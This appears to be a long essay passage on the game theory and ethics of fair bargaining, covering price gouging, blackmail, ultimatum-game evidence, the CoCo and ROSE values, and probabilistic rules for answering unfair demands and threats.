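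If several tugs were competing for the job, they would undercut one another until the price was just enough to keep tugs in business, including the cost of towing and something for the days spent waiting for a ship in trouble. Suppose that price was £200. The captain who asks for £5,050 would then be overcharging by £4,850, although the owner would rather pay than lose the ship. English judges took a similar view in the *Port Caledonia* case of 1903. A tug's master had demanded £1,000 to help a ship in danger and the ship's master had agreed, but the court cut the payment to £200.

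Wertheimer's test can also count against the seller who has the dealer's offer. If similar pianos sell for £45, then £45 is the fair price. His neighbour would pay up to £100, but in a competitive market he couldn't charge her more than other buyers just because she likes the piano more. The dealer's offer stops her from getting it for less than £30, but it doesn't entitle the seller to any of the extra she would be willing to pay.

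A competitive price is harder to find for silence than for a tow. When several tugs compete, the shipowner needs only one. But if several people held copies of the letters, the woman who wrote them would be worse off with each additional seller, because any one of them could expose her and she would have to pay them all. Wertheimer's test explains well what is wrong with overcharging in an emergency, but we need another theory as well to explain what is wrong with blackmail.

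Wertheimer's test is also limited because a competitive market can produce harsh terms. If thousands of destitute people are looking for work, competition will push wages down, and a very low wage may be fair by this test. An objector could say that the workers' poverty is the advantage that needs justifying, but the test rules out only the extra profit an employer could make by finding someone even more desperate than the rest.

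### Better than nothing

A deal that helps both sides seems better than no deal, even if it is unfair. Suppose the captain has no duty to put to sea in a storm. If he stays in harbour, the owner loses £10,000 and nobody can complain about him. If he goes out and charges £5,050, the owner is £4,950 better off than if the captain had stayed. It seems strange to blame him more for helping on bad terms than for not helping.

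According to Athanasiou and colleagues, Wertheimer argued for a presumption against interfering in mutually beneficial deals between informed, consenting parties, even when the deals are exploitative or unjust. In one of his examples, which Jeffrey Gauthier discusses, a mother's child will die without expensive surgery, and a lecherous millionaire offers to pay for it if she becomes his mistress. Wertheimer thought the offer was probably immoral but did not violate her rights. Banning such offers would take away her only chance of saving the child.

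He thought differently about an employer who offers a woman a job on condition that she sleeps with him. If the law forbids the condition, the employer will probably offer the job without it, because he still needs workers. A ban is therefore useful when the stronger party would still make a deal on fairer terms. By this reasoning, the court was right to cut the tug's payment only if tugs would still go out for £200. Like the policy test for blackmail, this test depends on what the stronger party would do if he couldn't get the higher price.

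Jeffrey Gauthier replies that Wertheimer looks at each deal too much in isolation. Wertheimer had compared the mother with a patient who must lose a gangrenous leg or die, since neither has a good alternative. But no law could make the leg healthy, whereas a public health service could pay for the child's surgery. Permitting deals like the millionaire's may also make life worse for people in the mother's position. Norman Daniels had similarly argued that, over time, a market offering extra pay for dangerous work tends to increase the inequalities that led workers to accept it, rather than help those workers.

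Athanasiou and colleagues give a different reason why a ban might help. In their example, a plumber usually charges $50 an hour but has no work today and would accept $25. His wealthy neighbour knows this and offers him $6 an hour. The plumber would rather work for $6 than watch television, but may feel that accepting would be degrading. If enough people refuse offers they find degrading, people who care only about money benefit, because buyers who can't tell the two kinds apart have to make better offers to everybody. A law against insulting offers could have the same effect. This works only if the neighbour would pay more rather than do without a plumber, so it meets Wertheimer's condition.

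### What people reject

Experiments with the Ultimatum Game show how much money people will give up to avoid a division they dislike. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first well-known version in 1982 with 21 pairs of students in Cologne. Seven Proposers offered an even split, the most common proposal, and the average offer was a little over a third of the money. Offers were higher in later experiments. In 2004, Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that Proposers offered 40% on average and Responders rejected 16% of offers.

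A much larger set of classroom experiments supports the idea that people treat an even split as special. In 2020, Po-Hsuan Lin and colleagues analysed around 20,000 observations of trading and ultimatum bargaining. They found that responders accepted equal offers more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones.

Societies differ in which offers they treat as unfair. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies and found that average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never rejected a low offer. The Au and Gnau of New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver under an obligation. A second project in 2006, with 1,762 adults from 15 populations, found that people in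 every population were more willing to punish less equal offers, but that some populations were far more willing to punish than others.

How the Proposer got the role also matters. In a 1994 study by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, Proposers earned the role by doing well in a quiz and then acted as sellers naming a price. Average offers fell from a little over 40% to about 30%, and Responders still accepted most of them. This fits the view that people object less to strength if they think someone came by it properly. It also suggests that the even split in the usual version arises partly because a coin toss or a list decides who proposes, so neither player has a better claim to the money.

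The game is closest to the case of the tug, because the Responder has no one else to bargain with. It is less like the case of the letters, because a Responder who rejects an offer ends up no poorer than she started.

### What people call unfair

In 1986, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published a telephone survey that asked residents of Toronto and Vancouver about everyday prices. In the best-known question, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people asked, 82% called the increase unfair.

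Two other survey questions help show what people objected to. In one, a landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job near the house and is unlikely to move, so he raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. Of 157 people, 91% thought this was unfair. In the other, a shortage raises the wholesale price of lettuce, and a grocer passes the increase on to customers. Of 101 people, 79% found this acceptable. Most respondents accepted a higher price when the seller's costs had risen, but not when the seller had merely noticed that the buyer needed something badly. Kahneman and colleagues attributed this to a belief that customers are entitled to the usual price and firms to their usual profit.

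Surveys in other countries found similar attitudes. Robert Shiller, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov asked people in Moscow and New York in 1990 whether it was fair for flower sellers to raise their prices on a holiday, when demand is high. About two-thirds in each city said no, although the Muscovites had grown up with prices set by the state. Bruno Frey and Werner Pommerehne found that about four-fifths of their respondents in Zurich and Berlin thought it unfair to raise prices when demand exceeded supply.

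These answers don't match any of the philosophers' theories exactly. The hardware store didn't cause the snow, so it satisfies Gauthier's proviso. It may also pass Wertheimer's test, because many competing stores might also charge $20 on a morning when everyone wants a shovel. People seem to compare the price with yesterday's, which is closer to Nozick's "normal course of events".

Such judgments are good evidence about what people will resist and where they are likely to find a focal point. A shop that ignores them may lose customers, and a Proposer who ignores them will often get nothing. But these judgments are weaker evidence about what is fair. The Machiguenga's readiness to accept 15% doesn't show that 15% is a fair share, any more than twenty years of payments make a gang's £50 a week fair. The people in the shovel survey also judged the price without knowing who would get the shovels.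 Some of them might change their minds if a price of $15 let the first man in the queue buy three, while a price of $20 left one for a nurse who has to get to work.

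## Can a rule for dividing gains ignore the power to harm?

Under the CoCo rule, the woman who wrote the letters pays £45 for silence, and she would pay more if the man who holds them found a cheaper or crueller way to use them. Kalai and Kalai proved that no other rule meets all their axioms, so a rule that doesn't reward new ways of doing harm must break at least one of them. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor has tried to work out which axiom to give up and what rule to use instead.

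### A car with no steering wheel

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor blames the axiom that gaining an option never lowers a player's share. The counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose a driver who swerves alone pays the other £10, neither pays if both swerve, and a crash costs each of them £100. If one car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve and pay its driver £10. If a mechanic then fits a wheel, the drivers are equals, and the opponent can insist that they take turns to swerve. The option to swerve has then reduced the first driver's average gain from £10 to nothing.

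The same axiom helps to produce the payment for silence. Diffractor's sketch of the proof, applied to the letters, starts with a man whose only option is to release them and an author who has a button that would destroy them and send him £45. She would press it, since she would otherwise lose £100. If gaining an option can't lower his share, he must still get at least £45 once he is also able to keep quiet. She could then get the same result by paying him £45 for his silence, so taking the button away changes nothing. Diffractor objects to the step in which the man gains the option to keep quiet and still gets at least £45, because the fact that the author might pay someone who couldn't avoid harming her is no reason to pay someone who could.

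Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom with an example of two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gains $1 and the other gains $5. Otherwise neither gains anything. While both sprinklers work, the CoCo rule has one neighbour water the lawn and the other pay $2, so each gains $3. If a neighbour whose sprinkler broke could enjoy the lawn without paying, that neighbour would gain $5, so each would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. The neighbour with the working sprinkler could also fight back by telling a gardener to water the lawn only if the other pays $4. Kalai and Kalai accept that the $5 may be reasonable if one neighbour owns the lawn and the other just likes looking at it. For a shared lawn, though, dropping the axiom may remove an incentive to build weapons but give people a reason to break their own tools.

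Giving up a different axiom can make things worse. Kalai and Kalai also discuss a rival rule that compares what each party could be sure of getting without the other's cooperation. This rule keeps the axiom about options, but it can favour a player who would end up with less than the other player whatever happened, because it ignores how much carrying out a threat would hurt the person making it. The author can be sure only of losing no more than £100, and the man can be sure of losing nothing, so she would have to pay him £50, even if releasing the letters cost him £1,000.

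### Fallbacks that people would carry out

In Nash's model of threats, the man plans to release the letters only because he expects the author to settle. If talks sometimes failed, he would regret the plan. Diffractor's first repair starts from fallbacks that each side would want to carry out, given what the other side is doing, and splits the gains over those fallbacks equally.

A Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but Diffractor prefers a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players can also follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light. The signal recommends a move to each player, and no player can do better by ignoring the recommendation if the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but some correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and tossing a coin to choose between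 two correlated equilibria gives another one.

This works well for the letters. Without a deal, the man would rather keep quiet, so both parties start at £0, there is nothing to divide, and the author pays nothing. The hot-dog vendors keep the $95 and $145 they had under the CoCo rule, because each really would go to the beach if they couldn't agree.

Many games, however, have too many such fallbacks. In Chicken, one driver can go straight while the other swerves, and neither will want to change course. The drivers could also decide who swerves by tossing a coin with any bias, so the fallback might give the first driver anything from −£10 to £10. All these outcomes already have the highest possible total, which leaves no further gain to divide, so the choice of fallback determines what each driver gets. The letters example also becomes a problem if the man's plans count as moves. If he plans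 to release the letters unless the author pays £60, paying is her best reply, and he loses nothing by having that plan as long as she pays. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which applies bargaining theory to agents that can't communicate, likewise treats the disagreement point as something theorists must derive from further axioms or a further game.

Under the repair, tiny changes can also have large effects. Suppose handing the letters to a newspaper still costs the man £10 in trouble. If the newspaper offers £9.99, he would lose a penny by selling, so his fallback is silence and the author pays nothing. If it offers £10.01, he would gain a penny, so his fallback is publication, which would cost the author £100. If they split the gains from avoiding publication equally, she pays him about £50 because the newspaper offered 2p more. A man who learned to take slightly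 more than £10 worth of pleasure in exposing people would gain about as much.

A reader of Diffractor's post pointed out this incentive to change one's preferences before bargaining, and also raised a deeper objection based on updateless decision theory. Diffractor distrusts the harsh fallback because nobody would want to carry it out when the time came. On the updateless view, an agent should choose the policy that does best overall, and that might be to release the letters if the talks fail, if this policy gets the author to pay. The man's threat would then be a sound policy and not a bluff, and the CoCo rule would be right to give it weight.

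This shows that a harsh fallback can be rational, but the author can choose a policy too. If she never pays, his policy costs him £10 and gains him nothing. But two drivers will crash if each adopts a policy of going straight and treats the other's policy as a threat to ignore. The reader suggested using whatever really happens when bargaining breaks down as the disagreement point. This would be realistic but hard to measure, because nobody sees the outcome of a conflict that people avoid. The reader thought the best evidence might come from cases where bargaining does fail.

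### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed another repair, the *ROSE value*. The name stands for Random-Order Surplus Extraction, where the surplus is the gains from trade. For two parties who can pay each other, it keeps the CoCo rule's axioms about reaching the largest total, adding fixed sums and ignoring redundant actions. It also has these properties:

- A tiny change in the payoffs has only a tiny effect on the shares.
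- Each party gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself without a deal.
- Giving the parties free ways to destroy each other's utility changes nothing.

The last property concerns what Diffractor calls the *destruction game*, which is any game with added buttons that let the players destroy one another's utility, up to some limit. Pressing a button doesn't reduce the player's own utility, and a player can do it alongside any other move. Diffractor explained to a reader that the limits can be as unequal as one likes, so one player might be able to ruin another who can do nothing in return. The property requires that the players' shares stay the same as in the original game, so nobody gains by having a button. A player who would slightly enjoy pressing one can get only slightly more for not pressing it, because small changes to the game have small effects.

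The value is easiest to work out when one party can act and the other can only pay, as with the letters. The party who can act gets what he would have got from his best option, and the other party gets the rest. The man's best option is to keep quiet, which gives him £0, so the author pays nothing. But if a newspaper would pay him £30 for the letters, he could clear £20 by selling them. The author then has to pay him £20 for his silence, plus a penny to make silence the better choice.

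Diffractor proved that no other division has the properties wanted in this one-sided case. With the £30 newspaper, the proof goes like this:

1. Imagine that the man can either keep quiet, which leaves both at £0, or press a button that gives him £20 and costs the author £20. He can guarantee himself £20, and she can guarantee that she loses no more than £20. Their total can't be more than £0, so he gets exactly £20 and she loses exactly £20.
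2. Give him a free way to destroy her utility. By the last property, the shares stay the same.
3. Let him sell the letters, which gives him £20 and costs her £100. He could already get this result by pressing the button and destroying another £80 of her utility, so the new option is redundant and the shares stay the same.
4. Take away the button and the free way to destroy her utility. He has lost options, so he can't get more than £20, but he can still guarantee himself £20 by selling. He therefore gets £20, and she pays it.

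The last step assumes that losing options never helps him. That was false in Chicken, but it is more plausible here because the author can only pay.

The three rules set these prices for silence:

| | No newspaper | Newspaper would pay £10.01 | Newspaper would pay £30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | £45 | About £50 | £60 |
| Equal split from a best-reply fallback | £0 | About £50 | £60 |
| ROSE value | £0 | 1p | £20 |

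### Taking turns to go first

When both parties can act, the result depends on who commits first. Diffractor's solution is to work out the result when each party in turn has the *initiative*, meaning the right to commit first, and to average the two.

Suppose Vendor 1 has the initiative and commits to selling hot dogs at the beach. Without a deal, Vendor 2 would go there too and make $100. If Vendor 2 went to the airport instead, it would make $80 and Vendor 1 would make $100. Vendor 1 can therefore pay Vendor 2 $20 to go to the airport, and keep $80. But they would make the most together, $240, if they swapped places. Vendor 2 offers to guarantee Vendor 1 its $80 in return for the swap, and keeps the other $160.

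If Vendor 2 has the initiative, it commits to the beach. Vendor 1 would make $50 by following it there and $40 at the airport, so Vendor 2 pays Vendor 1 $10 to go to the airport and keeps $190. On average, Vendor 1 gets $65 and Vendor 2 gets $175.

In general, let *T* be the largest total the parties can reach together, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be what the first and second parties could extract with the initiative. The first party's share is:

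(*T* + *s*₁ − *s*₂) / 2

The ROSE value gives Vendor 1 $30 less than the CoCo rule does because it gives less weight to the harm Vendor 1 could do. By going to the beach instead of the airport, Vendor 1 would gain $10 and cost Vendor 2 $100. If Vendor 1 also found a free way to spoil $50 worth of Vendor 2's stock, the CoCo rule would raise Vendor 1's share by $25, but its ROSE value would stay the same. Spoiling the stock would lower what Vendor 2 could make alone, but it would lower the two vendors' total by the same amount, so Vendor 1 could extract no more than before.

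The party without the initiative is deliberately naive and does what is best for itself once the other has moved. If it could announce a policy for responding, the party with the initiative could announce a policy for responding to policies, and so on. Diffractor argues that at the higher levels each party's best strategy is to threaten to do as much harm as possible unless the other gives way.

The ROSE value gives the driver £10 without the steering wheel and £0 with it, as Diffractor wanted. It also gives $5 to the neighbour with the broken sprinkler, the result Kalai and Kalai feared. Applying the rule to the situation before the sprinkler broke could avoid rewarding sabotage, but the parties would then have to agree on when their dealings began.

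### When the parties can't pay each other

Luke and Matthew, the pianist and the trumpeter, can divide the evenings between them but can't exchange money. Each gets 18 units of utility when only he plays. When an evening moves from Luke to Matthew, Luke loses 9 units and Matthew gains 14, so the method counts 9 of Luke's units as equal to 14 of Matthew's. It then selects a timetable that leaves both equally far short of their best outcomes. If they play on alternate evenings, Luke is 4.5 units short on average and Matthew is 7 short, which are equal at that rate.

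Luke therefore plays every other evening, compared with 17 evenings in 43 under Braithwaite's method and one in 14 under Nash's. Matthew gets no advantage from preferring noise to silence. In such cases, the disagreement point matters only if it limits how much one party can demand before the other walks away. Diffractor advises that if failing to agree suddenly means sharks will eat you, you should keep the same deal unless your old alternative was what stopped the other party from asking for more.

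If the Pareto frontier has several bends, the method can produce several ROSE points, each at least as good for both parties as tossing a coin to decide who gets his way. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over which point to choose. Each round should leave less to argue about, because the fallback if it fails would be better than before. Another reader replied that one obstinate player could still threaten to ruin everything over the little still in dispute. Diffractor had no proof that the process works, or that every game without payments has a ROSE point.

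### Three or more parties

Adding more parties caused a different problem. Economists often divide a group's gains by *Shapley values*, which give each member the average amount he or she adds when members join one at a time in a random order. Diffractor first combined this method with the two-party ROSE value, treating each group as one large player facing everyone else.

The combination fails in a shared house with a bomb that will explode unless someone puts in a dollar. Suppose the bomb counts as a player, with a payoff of $0 if it explodes and −$1 if it doesn't. The residents would lose far more than a dollar in an explosion. Any group that includes the bomb has to bear its cost, so adding the bomb makes almost every group a dollar worse off, and the bomb's share is therefore close to −$1. But the bomb can guarantee itself $0 by exploding, so it explodes.

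Diffractor's solution was to rank the players by initiative, in a random order, and let each claim whatever extra they enable those ranked above them to extract. This gives everyone, including the bomb, at least what they could guarantee themselves. But the method is complicated. Diffractor at first got the formulas for four players wrong, and finding a quick way to calculate the shares in large games remained an open problem.

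### Bread that is already baked

A reader raised an objection about honest sellers. A baker has made a loaf and can give it to a customer or throw it away. He gains nothing by throwing it away, so under the ROSE value the customer pays him a penny. By the same reasoning, the neighbour gets the piano for a penny, even though the seller was asking £60. Like the CoCo rule, the ROSE value has to treat the piano and the letters alike.

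The reader also suggested an answer, in which the baker phones the customer before he bakes, when the ingredients will cost him $1. If she is sure to want the loaf, she will promise to pay $1.01. If there is a 50% chance that she will want it, she can promise to pay $2.02 if she does. This covers the baker's costs and leaves him an average profit of only a penny. The right price is harder to calculate if she sometimes wants bread badly and sometimes only slightly. A tug captain could likewise charge enough to cover his days of waiting, but not much more.

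The baker does better if his insistence on a price counts as a move in the game. Diffractor gives the example of an object worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer. If nothing happens until they agree on a price, the ROSE price is $9, halfway between the two values. By this reasoning, the baker gets half of what the loaf is worth to his customer. But if the letters come out whenever the author and the man fail to agree on a price, the author gets £45 again. To give the baker a profit and the blackmailer nothing, we have to let the baker insist on a price but not the blackmailer, and nothing in the payoffs justifies that difference.

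### Threats with a condition

The destruction game covers only harm that someone can add to any outcome, but a blackmailer usually threatens to do harm only if the victim refuses to pay. Suppose the man can leave the letters with a friend who will publish them unless the author pays £60. If he has the initiative, he makes this arrangement first, and she does better by paying. If she has it, she commits first to paying nothing. The arrangement would then cost him £10, so he keeps quiet. On average, she pays £30.

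The man could do better by demanding just under £100, which would get him almost £50 on average. That is slightly more than he gets under the CoCo rule, so the ROSE value gives the author no protection in this case. It helps a lot in other cases, such as Diffractor's example of a conditional threat that would make the threatener $10 better off and the victim $100 worse off. The victim would pay $10 to prevent it and keep the rest of the gains. The threatener's payment therefore depends on how much he would gain by carrying out the threat, and no longer on how much it would hurt the victim.

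Another reader doubted that a rule should resist every conditional threat. Someone who will defend her gold if a thief breaks in is making such a threat, and it would be strange to divide the gold as if she wouldn't defend it. A rule that ignored conditional harm would have to either ignore her defence too or distinguish it from the blackmailer's arrangement with his friend.

Diffractor later announced a new rule meant to handle conditional threats, but found that it failed. Diffractor then reported a different rule that provably avoids the problem, though a lot of work remained. Diffractor's later posts were on other subjects, including updateless decision theory.

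Even a perfect rule would work only if both parties accepted it. If the man insists on the CoCo price of £45 and the author insists on the ROSE price of nothing, she still has to decide how to answer him.

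## How should an agent answer an unfair demand?

The simplest answer is to refuse everything below the fair point. A Proposer who knows that the Responder turns down every offer under $5 will offer $5, because lower offers get him nothing. If she accepted anything, he would offer $1. But flat refusal works badly when two honest people have slightly different ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky points out that if one player thinks the fair share is $5 and the other thinks it is $4.99, they lose the whole $10.

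Larger disagreements can be just as honest. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained AI systems to play a repeated game where two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. Both choosing B gives the highest total, while both choosing S is more equal, so a reasonable designer could aim for either. Systems from separate training runs did much worse together if their designers had given them different standards.

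Stastny and colleagues then built systems that could switch standards when they noticed their partner following a different one. These systems failed to coordinate with their partners only when they had no standard in common. But a system willing to follow either standard followed whichever one a stubborn partner insisted on. To avoid rewarding stubbornness, an agent has to be flexible in a way that leaves the stubborn party worse off.

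### Accepting less if the other side does too

Yudkowsky's rule is that an agent should do worse than the fair outcome only if its opponent does too, which leaves room for compromise. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* uses a four-round prisoner's dilemma as its example. In each round, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players can read each other's source code, so they can hold each other to an agreement.

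| | You | The other player |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate (your fair point) | 12 | 12 |
| The other player defects once (the demand) | 9 | 14 |
| Both always defect (no deal) | 8 | 8 |
| A compromise | 10 | 11 |

Accepting the demand would get you 9 instead of 8, but it would make you exploitable, so you should refuse.

Suppose the other player honestly thinks that about (11, 13) is fair. (The game allows slightly less than this, about 12.7 for the other player if you get 11, but the argument is the same.) The compromise of (10, 11) is a bad deal for you by your standard, but it also gives the other player less than the 12 they would get at your fair point. They gain nothing by having a different idea of fairness, so you can accept without encouraging unfair demands. The other player thinks the deal is slanted towards you, but can accept it for the same reason, since you get less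 than the 11 you would get at their fair point. A lottery with a 45% chance of your fair point, a 20% chance of the demand and a 35% chance of no deal would give you both these averages.

Yudkowsky suggests that each agent prepare a series of offers starting at its own fair point, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Each offer is worse for both sides than the one before, and the agent loses more than the opponent. Two agents whose ideas of fairness are similar enough should be able to agree on one of these offers. If the terms become too lopsided, an agent can stop and accept that there will be no deal.

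The best response also depends on the opponent's other opportunities. Suppose a customer wants unfairly cheap paperclips, and you respond by selling him half as many at a lower price. This doesn't hurt him if the shop next door will do the same, because he can buy the other half there and get all his paperclips for less.

### Giving each side what the other thinks is fair

Armstrong replied with a less wasteful proposal, in which each side receives what the other thinks is fair for it. If you think (12, 12) is fair and the other player thinks (11, 13) is fair, you get 11 and they get 12, which is better for both of you than (10, 11). Neither of you can gain by claiming a larger fair share, because each side's claim affects only what the other gets.

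This last feature is also the proposal's weakness. If the other player decides that (9, 14) is fair, you get 9 instead of 11, and they still get 12. They can lower your payoff without lowering their own, or threaten to. One participant in the discussion imagined "pirates", who choose whatever is worst for others when their own payoff is the same either way. Pirates wouldn't do this under Yudkowsky's system, since each step away from your fair point slightly lowers their own payoff.

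Armstrong's proposal could work badly in the case of the letters. The woman who wrote them thinks it is fair for her to pay nothing, and the man thinks it is fair for her to pay £60. Under the proposal, she loses £60 and he gains nothing, so she would have to burn the money or give it to someone he doesn't care about. He could make her lose £90 by deciding that £90 was fair.

One reply was that every system is open to threats of this kind. Even if the two sides tossed a coin to decide who would dictate the terms, one side could promise to set kinder terms if it won, in return for a concession. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a system should let an agent hurt people without losing anything itself. Another participant noted that Yudkowsky's proposal becomes Armstrong's if the penalty for disagreeing shrinks to zero. Agents who understand each other well can make the penalty very small,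 and even a tiny one is enough to control a pirate.

### Accepting by chance

A Responder in the Ultimatum Game can't make a counteroffer, but she can create a compromise by leaving her answer to chance. Let *T* be the sum to divide, *x* the Proposer's offer to her and *F* the share she thinks is fair for him. If she accepts with probability *p*, he gets *p* × (*T* − *x*) on average. His offer gains him nothing compared with the fair split as long as:

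*p* < *F* / (*T* − *x*)

If an even split of $10 is fair, she should accept $4 with a probability just under 5/6, and $1 with a probability just under 5/9. She should also leave him slightly worse off the lower he goes. Yudkowsky gives a formula that does this, which is to raise the fraction to the power 1.01. The results are:

| Offer to the Responder | Chance that she accepts | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average gain | Proposer's average gain against real people |
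|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | $1.80 |

A Responder who follows this rule would accept $4.99 about 99.8% of the time. A disagreement over a penny then costs the two players about two cents on average, whereas flat refusal would cost them $10.

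A Proposer can use the same rule against a Responder who insists on too much. If she will accept only $9, he can offer her $9 with a probability just under 5/9 and a smaller sum otherwise. She then averages less than the $5 she could have had by accepting a fair split.

Real people are much harsher than this towards offers of $3 or less. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), the offer that earns a Proposer the most is therefore usually well above zero, and in some studies as high as half. Yudkowsky suggests that harshness may make sense if some Responders are "doves" who accept nearly everything. Suppose you accept $3 with a probability of 70%, which leaves the Proposer $4.90 on average. If more than 1 in 14 Responders are doves who accept $3 with a probability of 90%, a Proposer who can't tell you apart from them averages over $5 by offering everyone $3. You would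 have to refuse more often to make this unprofitable.

People can also be too lenient. Among those who did well on a test of careful reasoning, 92% accepted an offer of $4. A Proposer facing them would average $5.52 by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering $5, which makes these Responders exploitable by Yudkowsky's standard.

A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay on using the rule in practice, objected that the rule gets no better offer from a rational Proposer than flat refusal does. This is right, since a Proposer who cares only about his average winnings will offer $5 under either policy, as long as he believes the Responder will follow it. Accepting by chance does better than flat refusal when he offers less anyway, perhaps because he has made a mistake or sincerely thinks $4 is fair. The reader also worried that an optimist might make a low offer in the hope of getting lucky.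 If the Proposer enjoys gambling, the Responder needs to accept low offers less often than the formula suggests, because the Proposer's average winnings understate what the gamble is worth to him.

### The same rule for threats

A Proposer gets nothing if the Responder refuses, but someone who carries out a threat may lose by it. To include threats, let *W* be what the other side gets if you give in, *L* what it gets if you refuse, and *F* what it gets at the fair point. A demand doesn't pay if *p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than *F*, so you can give in with any probability below:

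(*F* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*)

In one version of the game of Chicken, a driver who goes straight gains 5 if the other swerves, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve, neither gains anything, and if they crash, each loses 100. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver an average of 2, which seems fair. If the other driver commits himself to going straight, you can swerve about 97% of the time. He then averages 1.85, so he would have done better to agree to the coin toss. You lose about 4 on average, whereas you would lose 100 if you never swerved.

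Under the formula, the author of the letters can give in much less often when the man demands £60. If she pays, he gains £60, and if she refuses, he loses £10 by releasing the letters. If the fair price of silence is nothing, she can pay with a probability below 10 / (10 + 60), or 1/7.

| Demand | *W* | *L* | *F* | Give in less often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 out of $10 for the Proposer | 6 | 0 | 5 | 83% |
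| You must swerve | 5 | −100 | 2 | 97% |
| £60 for the piano, if £45 is fair | 60 | −10 | 45 | 79% |
| £60 for silence, if nothing is fair | 60 | −10 | 0 | 14% |
| £60 for silence, if releasing the letters is free | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The piano and letters cases have the same payoffs, but the buyer can say yes almost four times out of five and the author only one time in seven. This difference comes entirely from the fair point, so if £45 were a fair price for silence, the author could pay as often as the buyer.

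The chance of paying also depends on the size of the demand. If the man asked for £45, the author could pay just under 10/55 of the time, or about 18%. If he asked for £1, she could pay just under 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. But if releasing the letters costs him nothing, she should never pay, because any chance of payment would make the demand profitable.

A participant in Armstrong's discussion of borderline cases proposed a simpler limit, the cost of carrying out the threat divided by the payment. For the letters, this gives 10/60, or 1/6, which is too lenient because the man pays the £10 only when the author refuses. If she paid one time in six, he would on average gain £10 from her payments and lose £8.33 from releasing the letters, leaving him £1.67 ahead. The simpler limit would be right if making the threat cost him £10 whether or not she paid.

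### Unknown payoffs

These calculations require knowing what the other side stands to gain and lose. If the other driver would lose only 10 in a crash instead of 100, the limit on swerving falls from 97% to 80%. Someone who still swerved 97% of the time would let the other driver average about 4.6, more than twice his fair share.

If the woman who wrote the letters knows nothing about the man's costs, she should refuse, since even a small chance of payment might make his demand worthwhile. If she is sure only that releasing the letters would cost him at least £5, she can safely pay with a probability just under 5/65, or one time in 13.

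Releasing the letters may cost the man less than it seems to. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with twenty targets, who may want one of them to resist so that he can make an example of that person. If releasing the letters persuaded just one other victim to pay £60, the man would come out £50 ahead. Even a flat refusal wouldn't then make him regret his demand, so the author would need another way to deal with an opponent whom her policy can't influence.

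Uncertainty also makes honest trade harder. Suppose the owner of a used car would keep it for less than $5,000, and a buyer offers $5,500, saying the car is worth only $6,000 to him. If that is true, he is offering an even split and the owner should accept. If the car is worth $8,000 to him, he would keep $2,500 of the $3,000 gain, and the owner should accept less than 60% of the time. An owner who can't tell which is true must either lose some honest sales or let some liars profit. Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can always reach the Pareto frontier without sometimes rewarding people for lying about their preferences. Yudkowsky proposed his rule in response, to give up as little as possible.

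### Policies that others believe

A policy can influence a demand only if the person making the demand knows about the policy and believes it. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its writer tried this on an employer before an annual review, promising to stay with a probability of 100% after the highest rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the writer rolled a six on a ten-sided die, which meant staying.

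The employer was a financial company and the writer ran a team that analysed risk, so the managers were used to thinking in probabilities. A reader warned that in most other jobs the same approach would look like a nasty trick and permanently damage trust. The boss never saw the roll. The writer had offered to commit to the random number in advance in a form the boss could check later, but the boss didn't think this was necessary.

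Between strangers, the Responder may well need to commit in advance to rolling a die to decide whether to reject a low offer. Once she has an offer of $4, she does better by accepting it than by rolling. A causal decision theorist who hadn't committed in advance would therefore accept, and a Proposer who expected this would have no reason to offer $5. An updateless agent would roll the die even without an advance commitment, but the Proposer still needs some way to tell which kind of Responder he has met.

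### A slanted fair point

The formula protects whatever division the agent puts into it, including an unfair one. If a Responder decides that her fair share is $9, she will accept $5 with probability below 1/5. A Proposer who believes this and cares only about money will offer her $9. A Responder can therefore use the method to extort money as well as to resist extortion. The method depends on a separate argument about which advantages a party may fairly use.

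An agent doesn't gain by slanting its estimate of the fair share against someone who uses the same rule. Suppose the Responder claims that $6 is her fair share, while the Proposer thinks an even split is fair and offers $5. By her own rule, she accepts with a probability of less than 4/5, so both average less than $4. Both would have received $5 if she had accepted the even split. Yudkowsky thinks this gives agents a reason to estimate the fair share as others would, much as they would look for a focal point. But this works only if most agents start from similar ideas of fairness and choose their demands based on how others will respond. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that there is no strong reason to expect this even of very capable agents.

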